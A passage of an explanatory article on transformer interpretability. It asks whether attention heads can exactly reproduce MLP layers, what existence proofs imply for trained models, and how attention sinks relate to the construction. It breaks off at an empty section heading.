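# Expressive equivalence and learned mechanisms: what it shows that an attention layer can do the work of an MLP layer

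## Attention layers, MLP layers and two kinds of equivalence

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by passing the text through a stack of blocks with the same layout. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which applies a small network to each position separately.

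This division of labour is not strict. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, can compute exactly what an MLP layer computes, provided that the MLP layer uses a suitable activation function. The proof concerns weights that someone could choose by hand, whereas real models get their weights from gradient descent, which adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the prediction error. Showing whether gradient descent ever produces attention heads that do this work requires separate evidence.

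### The transformer block

At each position, the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. A last matrix turns that vector into a score for each possible next token.

Write $x_t$ for the vector at position $t$. An attention head adds to it

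$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_u)}.$$

The attention weights $A_{ts}$ set how much position $t$ takes from each position $s$. They are positive and sum to 1 over $s$. The query-key (QK) weights $W_{QK}$ determine them by comparing the vectors at the two positions. The output-value (OV) weights $W_{OV}$ determine what the head copies from position $s$ and in what form it reaches position $t$. The restriction $s \le t$ is the causal mask. It prevents a position from receiving anything from later ones, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs.

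The MLP layer adds

$$W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x_t + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$ maps the stream to a longer vector of hidden units, or neurons. The activation function $\sigma$, for instance $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, acts on each neuron separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back. Only $x_t$ appears in the formula, so an MLP layer does no token mixing, which means that its output at one position never depends directly on the vectors at other positions.

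Both formulas describe the classic design and leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists newer variants, such as gated MLP layers and attention layers whose heads share keys and values.

The two layers also differ in size. With the usual hidden layer of $4d$ neurons, $W_1$ and $W_2$ together have $8d^2$ parameters, while the query, key, value and output matrices of all the heads in a layer typically have $4d^2$. The MLP layer therefore has about two thirds of a block's parameters.

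### Why a translation looked useful

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, how a trained network produces its outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made an early and influential attempt to do this for transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

Attention makes this tractable because each head is a linear function of the stream once the attention weights $A_{ts}$ are recorded from one run and held fixed. The whole attention-only model is then linear too. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply the matrices together and read from the product which tokens a head attends to and which next tokens it makes more likely.

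Researchers found induction heads in two-layer models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so after "A B … A" it raises the score of B. This takes two heads. A head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next position. The induction head in the second layer then attends to a position carrying information about the current token and copies the token at that position. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are useless, which is good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

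The team had far more trouble with MLP layers. The activation function sits between $W_1$ and $W_2$, so nobody can simply multiply the two matrices together. They had little success with the alternative, interpreting neurons one at a time, and called this gap a major weakness of their work. They estimated that attention-only methods would cover less than the one third of parameters outside the MLP layers, since many heads in ordinary models interact with MLP layers.

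Huben and Morris say they translated MLP layers into attention heads because the methods for attention-only models should apply to an MLP layer if it is a sum of attention heads. Their translation is exact, but it requires one head per neuron.

Much later work instead uses transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer's output with only a few active units at a time. Barez and colleagues describe tools that replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders. The imitation is approximate, but researchers can often label the units. One widely used version of these tools holds the attention weights fixed and doesn't explain them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining them too.

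### Same function, different steps

The word "equivalent" can mean two things here. Expressive equivalence is a relation between types of layer. An MLP layer with weights $\theta$ computes a function $f_\theta$, and a set of attention heads with weights $\varphi$ computes a function $g_\varphi$. Attention heads can express everything that MLP layers can if, for every $\theta$, there is a $\varphi$ such that $g_\varphi(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for all inputs $x$. The reverse need not be true. An existence proof, also called a construction, establishes the relation by giving a recipe for $\varphi$. Neither the definition nor the proof involves data or training.

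A learned mechanism is the series of intermediate steps by which a trained network gets from input to output. Two trained networks have equivalent learned mechanisms if the steps of the first correspond to steps of the second, and if changing a step in one has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the other. Researchers have proposed several formal tests to make this definition precise.

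A toy example shows how much the two kinds of equivalence can differ. The function XOR takes two bits, $x$ and $y$, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two networks, A and B, each compute it with two hidden units. Network A outputs its first hidden unit minus twice its second, and network B outputs the sum of its hidden units.

| Input $(x, y)$ | Network A: ReLU$(x+y)$, ReLU$(x+y-1)$ | Network B: ReLU$(x-y)$, ReLU$(y-x)$ | Output of both |
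|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts the ones and applies a correction when the count reaches two. Network B measures how much each input exceeds the other. Their outputs agree on all four inputs, but their hidden units carry different information. A's hidden units have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so later layers could not recover which bit was on. B's hidden units have the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

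The networks also fail on different inputs when the second hidden unit is set to zero. A then wrongly returns 2 on (1, 1), while B wrongly returns 0 on (0, 1). Even with both units intact, their outputs differ on inputs outside the table, such as (0.5, 0.5), where A returns 1 and B returns 0. A proof that two networks match on all inputs rules out this last kind of difference, but not the others.

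With weights this simple, it is easy to see which steps each network takes, but this is harder in trained networks, even tiny ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly, then searched it exhaustively for explanations. They found many different parts of the network that could each compute XOR alone. They also tried two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under a standard test that alters internal values and checks the output. A network's mechanism is therefore well defined only relative to a stated criterion, and several incompatible explanations can meet the usual criteria.

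### Four claims and the evidence for each

People often confuse four claims when they argue about attention and MLP layers. The claims are easiest to tell apart when written out for a single case, such as attention heads doing the work of an MLP layer.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some attention weights compute what the MLP layer computes | A proof |
| Gradient descent reaches such weights | Training runs |
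| A given trained model has such weights | Measurements of its weights and activations |
| The model's behaviour depends on them | Interventions inside the model |

The claims get stronger down the table. If a model's behaviour depends on a mechanism, the model has that mechanism. If a trained model has it, training reached it at least once, and if training reached it, suitable weights exist. None of these implications holds in reverse. A proof that no suitable weights exist rules out all four claims.

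PARITY is the task on which theorists have most closely studied the gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn in training. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. Average sensitivity is the number of bits whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs of length $n$. For PARITY it is $n$, because every flip changes the answer, so no amount of training can make a one-layer transformer compute PARITY at every length. Two layers are enough, but the known two-layer constructions rely on impractical assumptions, such as position encodings that depend on the length of the whole input. Kozachinskiy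 and colleagues also constructed a four-layer transformer that avoids these assumptions, uses ordinary softmax attention and works with a causal mask.

Yet transformers consistently fail to learn PARITY. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, offer an explanation based on how much of the parameter space computes each function. They proved that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with many inputs on which flipping any one bit has little or no effect. PARITY has no such inputs, and the weights that compute it fill a region of zero volume. The theorem covers only transformers at initialisation, but their experiments found the same bias towards such functions in trained models.

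Whether training finds a particular solution also depends on the architecture, data and training procedure, so a result from one set-up may not hold for another. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. But *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis in which gradient descent has difficulty learning the majority function.

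Researchers need a measurement to support the claim that a particular model has a mechanism, and there is a simple one for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, fed models a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by the same sequence. They recorded how strongly each head attended from each repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. They scored every head this way in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

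Another common measurement is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for image patches containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely predict the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily predicted the count from the vectors for these patches, but changing the vectors had no effect on the answer.

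Testing for dependence therefore requires an intervention. The most common is ablation, which removes or neutralises a component to see what the model can no longer do. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output of chosen heads with its average and tested whether the models could still pick up a task from ten examples in the prompt. Many researchers had attributed this ability to induction heads. But some induction heads also behave like function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. In models above a billion parameters, when they left the strongest function vector heads intact, ablating induction heads hurt performance little more than ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still hurt performance badly.

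By another measure, though, the induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. Ablating them reduced the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text more than ablating function vector heads did. So a claim that a model depends on a head is incomplete without a specific behaviour.

A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret, since another component may do the same job. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A component is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when everything else is neutralised.

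Two other experiments involve the weights directly. In freezing, researchers keep one type of layer at its initial random weights and train the rest, to see what the model can learn without adjusting those layers. (This differs from holding attention weights fixed during a single run, as in the analysis of attention-only models.) In weight swapping, they copy a layer's weights from one trained model into another and check which behaviours transfer.

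Freezing a layer or leaving it out before training tests what gradient descent can find under that constraint, whereas ablating it afterwards tests how much a particular model came to rely on it. When a model is trained without MLP layers, its other layers can learn a different solution. When the MLP layers are removed after training, the remaining layers can't adjust, and their weights were learned with the MLP outputs present. It is therefore consistent for the first model to do well and the second to collapse.

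## Rewriting an MLP layer as attention heads

The weakest of the four claims is that suitable attention weights exist, and Huben and Morris proved it by writing the weights down. Their construction uses a match between two formulas. The activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid of the same input:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sig}(z), \qquad \mathrm{sig}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

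Softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights, produces the same sigmoid when there are only two scores. If the scores are $0$ and $-z$, the first gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. So a head that divides its attention between two positions can compute the sigmoid, and the vector it copies can include the factor $z$.

### One head for each neuron

If we leave out biases for now, a single neuron with input weights $w$ (a row of $W_1$) and output weights $u$ (a column of $W_2$) computes $z = w^\top x_t$ and adds $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u$ to the residual stream.

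To rewrite it, first add one token to the sequence, the bias token, and one coordinate to every vector. The new coordinate is 0 for ordinary tokens and 1 for the bias token, whose other coordinates are all 0. An ordinary token's vector becomes $(x_t, 0)$, and the bias token's vector is $(0, 1)$. Next, give the head a mask that lets each token see only itself and the bias token. Then set the head's weights to

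$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -w \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} u\,w^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With these QK weights, a token's score with itself is 0 and its score with the bias token is $-w^\top x_t = -z$. Softmax therefore puts weight $\mathrm{sig}(z)$ on the token itself and the remaining $1 - \mathrm{sig}(z)$ on the bias token. The OV weights turn the token's own vector into $z\,u$ and the bias token's vector into zero. The head's output is the weighted sum

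$$\mathrm{sig}(z)\cdot z\,u + (1-\mathrm{sig}(z))\cdot 0 = \mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u,$$

which is what the neuron adds.

Here is the same calculation for a neuron with $w = (1, -1)$ and $u = (0.5, 2)$. The matrices are

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(2, 1)$, $z = 2 - 1 = 1$. The scores are 0 and $-1$, so the attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269. The OV weights map the token to $(0.5, 2)$, and multiplying by 0.731 gives $(0.366, 1.462)$. The MLP neuron computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) = 0.731$ and multiplies it by $u$, which gives the same result.

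| Input | $z$ | Attention to itself | Attention to bias token | Output of head and neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | (0.366, 1.462) |
| (5, 1) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | (1.964, 7.856) |
| (1, 3) | −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | (−0.119, −0.477) |

The head attends almost entirely to the current token when the neuron is strongly active, and mostly to the bias token when the neuron is nearly off. It copies nothing from the bias token.

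A whole MLP layer needs one such head for each neuron. An attention layer adds up its heads' outputs, just as $W_2$ adds up the neurons' contributions, so the two layers' outputs match. An extra coordinate that equals 1 for every ordinary token lets the heads include the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. The bias token attends only to itself and receives zero from these heads, so its vector stays the same from layer to layer. The model's original heads need a mask that stops ordinary tokens from attending to it. In a causal model, it must come first in the sequence so that every position can attend to it.

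Huben and Morris also proved that attention heads can carry out the parts of an MLP layer separately. An early version of the construction replaced one MLP layer with three attention layers, which applied $W_1$, SiLU and $W_2$ in turn. The combined version needs only one attention layer because a head, like a neuron, applies a linear map, then a nonlinear function, then another linear map.

### Where the match is only approximate, or fails

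The theorem covers SiLU and rescaled copies of it. Multiplying the QK weights by a number $k$ makes the head compute $z \cdot \mathrm{sig}(kz)$, which approaches ReLU as $k$ grows. The largest error is about $0.28/k$, so $k = 100$ keeps it below 0.003. GeLU, the activation function in GPT-2 and GPT-3, multiplies $z$ by the cumulative normal distribution instead of a sigmoid. The usual sigmoid approximation sets $k = 1.702$ and is off by up to about 0.02 per neuron. Larger values of $k$ don't reduce this error, because they move the function toward ReLU. Rewriting a GPT-2 MLP layer with one head per neuron therefore approximates the layer closely but not exactly.

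Layer normalisation causes a different problem because its standard form subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. The added coordinate would no longer be 0 for ordinary tokens, and its value would vary from token to token. The construction needs a normalisation step that doesn't change this coordinate. RMSNorm, a common variant that rescales the vector without subtracting the average, is less of a problem because it keeps the zero at zero, and the extra coordinate changes the scale only by a constant factor, which the weights can absorb.

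The constructed heads also need a mask that hides every earlier token except the bias token, whereas an ordinary language model applies the same causal mask to every head. Huben and Morris proved that a head's own weights can imitate any mask to within an arbitrarily small error. Their method gives each position its own coordinate and adds a very large number to the score of every permitted pair, so that softmax gives the other pairs almost no weight. For GPT-3, with its context of 2,048 tokens, this adds about 17% to the width of the residual stream. It also requires QK matrices of rank much higher than 128, the most that GPT-3's heads allow. Huben and Morris warn of "poor training behavior". Weight decay, which pulls large weights towards zero during training, would erode the imitation mask. Dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network during training, would also break it, because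 each pattern relies on single large entries with no backup.

Gated MLP layers raise a more basic difficulty. In these layers, each neuron multiplies two different linear functions of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. If that function is a sigmoid, the neuron adds

$$\mathrm{sig}(a^\top x)\,(c^\top x)\,u,$$

and a single head can still do the job. Put $-a$ in the QK matrix where $-w$ was, and $u\,c^\top$ in the OV matrix. An ordinary SiLU neuron is the special case $a = c$, so a head is slightly more flexible than the neuron it was designed to copy.

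Llama 2 uses a different gate, SwiGLU, whose formula appears in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). Each neuron adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(a^\top x)\,(c^\top x)\,u = \mathrm{sig}(a^\top x)\,(a^\top x)(c^\top x)\,u.$$

A SwiGLU neuron has one more linear factor than the constructed head. The head multiplies a sigmoid, which is never zero, by the linear function in its OV weights, so its output is zero only on a single hyperplane. The neuron is zero on two hyperplanes, $a^\top x = 0$ and $c^\top x = 0$. If these coincide, the neuron's linear factors combine into a square, which never changes sign, while the head's output does.

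Even with more heads, the translation isn't exact for inputs of every size. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head's output can grow no faster than the vectors it copies. Doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output of a SwiGLU neuron, which no fixed number of heads in one layer can match. Normalisation limits the range of inputs, and within that range many heads together can approximate the neuron, but this loses the one-to-one correspondence between heads and neurons that made the translation attractive. The theorem therefore fits the MLP layers of 2020 better than those of Llama 2 and the many later models with similar gates.

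### The price in heads

GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons in each layer, so the conversion increases the number of heads per layer to about 3,000. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads and 49,152 neurons, or 512 neurons per head. Standard attention code would also do mostly unnecessary computation for the new heads. For a text of 1,000 tokens, it would compute about a million scores per head, although only two per token are needed.

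In an online forum discussion of an early version, one reader admired the construction but thought these numbers ruled it out for real models. Another thought a 250-fold increase might make the result irrelevant even for theory, and asked whether a tighter conversion was possible. That reader suggested measuring an exchange rate by training one kind of layer to imitate the other at various sizes. The post's author agreed that the conversion was hopelessly inefficient and saw no obvious way to use fewer heads, since the argument uses one for each hidden unit, but still hoped it could help interpretability researchers.

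The objection is decisive for anyone who wants to run a model, but it matters much less in theoretical work, where the number of heads is often irrelevant. Suppose someone proves that no attention-only transformer can perform a certain task, whatever its masks and number of heads, even with a constant token. Then no transformer with SiLU MLP layers can perform it either, because the theorem converts each of them into an attention-only model. The head count also doesn't determine whether the conversion is useful for interpretability, since researchers could study the converted weights without running the model. That depends on whether they would learn anything new from the weights.

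### Would attention tools now explain MLP layers?

The two calculations that Elhage and colleagues made from a head's weights also work for a constructed head. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $v_o$ be the vector that turns the final stream into a score for token $o$. The calculation for attention gives $-w^\top e_i$, the score between token $i$ and the bias token. The calculation for next tokens gives $(v_o^\top u)(w^\top e_i)$, the effect of token $i$ on the score of token $o$. Both can be computed from the original neuron, because $w^\top e_i$ measures how strongly token $i$ excites it and $v_o^\top u$ measures how much the neuron promotes token $o$. The constructed head reads from the same direction $w$ and writes to the same direction $u$, so the conversion does not help explain what the neuron does.

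Holding the attention weights fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did, doesn't help either. In a constructed head, the attention weight is the sigmoid, so holding it fixed removes the entire nonlinearity from the analysis. Researchers could do the same to an MLP layer directly, by recording $\mathrm{sig}(z)$ for every neuron during one run and treating it as a constant.

The same happens with the newer method of Kamath and colleagues, which explains why a head attends where it does. They write the vectors at the two positions as sums of interpretable features and expand the attention score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In an ordinary head, these pairs can be informative. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, some heads attend to the right option partly because of a feature that marks correct answers. In a constructed head, the second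 position is always the bias token, which never changes, so the pairs reduce to a list of how much each feature contributes to $w^\top x_t$, which is the standard breakdown of a neuron's input.

Huben and Morris have a better argument, based on the number of heads. If an MLP layer is equivalent to about 500 times as many heads as an attention layer has, researchers may have made less progress on MLP layers simply because there was more to interpret. If so, tools that can interpret an attention-only model with 10,000 heads should do about as well on a model with 20 heads and ordinary MLP layers.

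Later work supports part of this argument. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from attention layers instead and splits them into many small heads. Its trained replacement layers have about 6,000 heads for Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, and 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Each new head writes to a single direction in the residual stream, as a neuron does, and only 64 or 128 are active at each token. He, Wang and colleagues compare these heads to gated units, with the QK weights acting as the gate and the value weights as a linear reader. The heads constructed from an MLP layer have the same form, so trained attention and MLP layers may be easier to compare when both consist of thousands of small units.

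Yet the extra heads made attention easier to interpret. Some of the small heads in Pythia were cleaner, more specialised versions of known types, such as an induction head for the word "you". On an automated test of how well short descriptions predict a unit's activity, the small heads did about as well as sparse autoencoder features, another popular kind of interpretable unit. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the rest. He and colleagues had trained the heads to be active rarely, and this mattered more for interpretability than the number of heads.

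Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give another reason why MLP layers are hard to interpret in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Interpretable features usually involve a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A feature spread over a thousand neurons is also spread over a thousand heads after the layer is rewritten as attention heads. Transcoders help because they replace the neurons with different units, while rewriting the layer as attention heads keeps the original units.

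The hope also depended on attention heads being easy to understand, and they have not been. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues wrote that their group had largely learned to break MLP computation into steps, and that attention was the major missing piece. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found attention heads harder to visualise than neurons because a head has two sets of weights that do different jobs, it usually reads and writes many directions, and its behaviour depends on the whole preceding text. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku had three unrelated uses. It linked the two halves of years such as 1776, the pieces of long words, and successive line breaks. The team could see all three uses, but they had to try every year to discover that, among years, the head responds strongly only to 1000 through 1986.

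Constructed heads have none of these complications. Each reads one direction, writes one direction and attends to two positions. They are simple in the same way neurons are, so tools built to untangle complicated heads are of little use on them.

### Attention over fixed keys

There is an older and looser way to see an MLP layer as attention. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) starts from an MLP layer without biases and replaces ReLU with softmax:

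$$W_2\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_1 x_t) = \sum_i a_{ti}\, u_i.$$

The result has the form of an attention head. The token's vector $x_t$ serves as the query, the rows of $W_1$ as keys and the columns $u_i$ of $W_2$ as values. Unlike ordinary keys and values, these do not depend on the text. The 2019 paper uses this parallel to motivate a model whose attention heads can also attend to learned, fixed vectors. The parallel treats the whole MLP layer as one head and each neuron as a position it can attend to, whereas the theorem uses a separate head for each neuron.

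The parallel is suggestive but not an equivalence, because replacing ReLU with softmax changes the function. With ReLU, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Suppose two neurons have inputs of 1 and 1. ReLU returns 1 and 1, and softmax returns 0.5 and 0.5. If the first input rises to 3, ReLU returns 3 and 1, but softmax returns 0.881 and 0.119, so the second neuron's output falls although its input has not changed. If both inputs are $-3$, ReLU returns 0 for both neurons, but softmax still returns 0.5 and 0.5.

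Softmax attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. The bias token in the theorem solves this problem by giving the head a place to attend that contributes nothing. Trained models have a similar solution.

### Do trained heads resemble the constructed ones?

In many language models, attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. It also examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the first token, whose value vector is the smallest in the sequence, so it adds very little to the residual stream.

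The similarity to the constructed heads is more than visual. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, measured value vectors in several models with ordinary softmax attention and found that the first token's was consistently close to zero. Explicitly setting it to zero barely affected performance. Attention to the first token therefore works as a volume control for the rest of the head. Write $a_{ts}$ for the score between positions $t$ and $s$ before softmax, and number the first token 1. The share of attention left for all the other tokens is

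$$1 - A_{t1} = \mathrm{sig}\Big(\log \sum_{s=2}^{t} e^{a_{ts}} - a_{t1}\Big).$$

This is a sigmoid gate. If the only other position the head can see is the current one, the sum has a single term and the gate becomes $\mathrm{sig}(a_{tt} - a_{t1})$. The constructed weights give $a_{tt} = 0$ and $a_{t1} = -z$, so the gate is $\mathrm{sig}(z)$, as in the theorem. The constructed head is thus a special case of the arrangement that Fu and colleagues describe.

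A second proof helps explain why training would find such a token. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considered a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax attention model that does this almost perfectly must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. In deeper models, at least one layer must do so at some position without a trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the task without attending to the first token. When Ran-Milo trained both kinds of model, only the softmax models developed sinks.

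This proof bears more directly on trained models than a construction does. Ran-Milo shows that every solution to the task has a sink, so any model trained successfully on the task must have one. The open question is how closely what real heads do resembles the task, and the apostrophe head is an encouraging example.

The first token in a trained model still differs somewhat from the theorem's bias token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the smallest GPT-2 model produces its sink. The first MLP layer turns the first token's position encoding into a vector with a few very large coordinates. In later layers, the key weights and a constant term in the queries pick out those coordinates. Normally, tokens in the second half of a text gave 56% of their attention to the first position, averaged over the heads in most of the deeper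 layers. This fell to 25% without the constant term in the queries, and to 28% when they skipped all the MLP layers. Swapping the MLP-processed position signals of the first two tokens reduced it to 3.5%, while swapping their raw position encodings left it almost unchanged.

In GPT-2, an MLP layer helps create the token that attention heads use as a sink, whereas Huben and Morris introduced their bias token to do without MLP layers. Other architectures lack some of the parts that GPT-2 uses and still develop sinks, so sinks can form in other ways. The constant term in GPT-2's queries raises the score of the first position equally for every token, but in the constructed head the bias token's score has to vary with the current token, because that variation is the neuron's computation.

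Some recent models have a built-in sink for attention that a head doesn't need. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned constant to the denominator of the softmax, which has the same effect as a token with a value vector of exactly zero. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of the same device in which some heads moved their spare attention to the new sink while others continued to use the first token. MiniMax's final design left the sink out. Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the current token. If such a head attended only to its own position, it would be a set of sigmoid-gated neurons that share a gate.

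Trained heads, however, mostly use their gates differently. The apostrophe head switches on to copy from another position. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens' vectors blend over many layers, a problem related to rank collapse. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the first token. A constructed head never copies from another ordinary token, so it has no blending to limit.

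To act as a neuron, a head must also put the rest of its attention on the current token. Heads that attend to the current token exist, at least in small models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes one that attends almost entirely to the current token and appears to help predict common short sequences. But a head that always attends only to the current token is a linear map. To be a neuron, it must shift its attention between the current token and a resting position as the input changes. The direction that controls this shift must also match the direction the head copies, or the result is a gated neuron rather than a SiLU neuron. None of these studies was designed to look for heads that meet all these conditions.

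Broader evidence suggests that attention layers do some of the work of MLP layers. In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) found that the outputs of attention heads in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model tended to point in the same direction as the current token's own value vector, increasingly so in later layers. Zhai interprets this to mean that attention uses a significant part of its capacity to transform the current token, which the MLP layer can already do. The measurement alone doesn't establish this, because the value vectors of different tokens in a text also tend to resemble each other, so a head can produce a similar output by copying from other tokens.

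Zhai then trained models that remove from each head's output the component along the token's own value vector. A constructed head could not do a neuron's work in such a model, because it outputs only multiples of that vector and all of its output would be removed. With MLP layers present, the modified models reached a lower loss than standard ones at all three sizes tested. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 0.26 percentage points in the smallest model (0.7 billion parameters) and by 1.36 points in the largest (2.7 billion).

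## Moving information between positions: what an MLP layer cannot do

Attention heads can do the work of an MLP layer, but the reverse is false, because an MLP layer cannot copy anything from one position to another, whatever its weights or number of neurons.

An MLP layer applies the same function $m$ at every position, so its output at position $i$ is $m(x_i)$. Suppose two inputs have the same vector at position $i$ but different vectors at an earlier position $j$. The MLP layer gives the same output at $i$ for both inputs. An attention head that copies from $j$ to $i$ gives different outputs, so no choice of $m$ can match it on both. Stacking MLP layers doesn't help, because residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation also work on one position at a time. The output at $i$ is still a function of $x_i$ alone, however many layers there are.

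For example, an MLP layer fails at a copying task where the input is two random bits, $a$ and then $b$, and the model must output $a$ at the second position.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Correct output at the second position | What an MLP layer receives there |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The MLP layer receives the same input in the first and third rows, but the correct answers differ, so it can do no better than 50% accuracy and an average loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If $a$ were one of 50,000 equally likely tokens, the loss could not fall below $\log 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats. A single attention head solves either version by attending to the first position and copying the token there.

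### What the two kinds of proof imply for trained models

The copying proof covers every setting of the MLP layer's weights, so it holds for every trained model. In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that combines vectors from different positions, so if changing an early word changes the prediction at a later position, attention must have carried the difference there, directly or through positions in between.

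By contrast, Huben and Morris's existence proof is compatible with any observation of a trained model, because gradient descent may never come near the weights they constructed.

The impossibility proof shows that attention moves the information, but not what the model computes before, during or after the move. Suppose a model reads a letter at one position and must output the next letter of the alphabet at another. An MLP layer at the first position could convert the letter before an attention head copies it, the head's OV weights could convert it during the copy, or an MLP layer at the second position could convert it afterward.

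If the answer depends on both tokens, there is a further possibility. Suppose the model must output the XOR of the two bits at the second position. A head could copy $a$ there, and an MLP layer could then compute XOR in the same way as either of the small networks compared earlier. But one head can also do the job alone. Write the bits as $-1$ and $1$, and let the vectors at the two positions be $x_1 = (a, 1)$ and $x_2 = (b, 0)$, where the second coordinate marks the first position. Set

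$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second position's score with the first is then $5ab$, and its score with itself is $5b^2 = 5$. If the bits are equal, both scores are 5 and the first position gets half the attention. If they differ, the scores are $-5$ and $5$, and the first position gets about 0.00005 of the attention. A head that copies only the marker coordinate therefore outputs 0.5 for equal bits and almost 0 for different ones. The impossibility proof applies to both solutions, although only the first needs the MLP layer.

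### What attention cannot do alone

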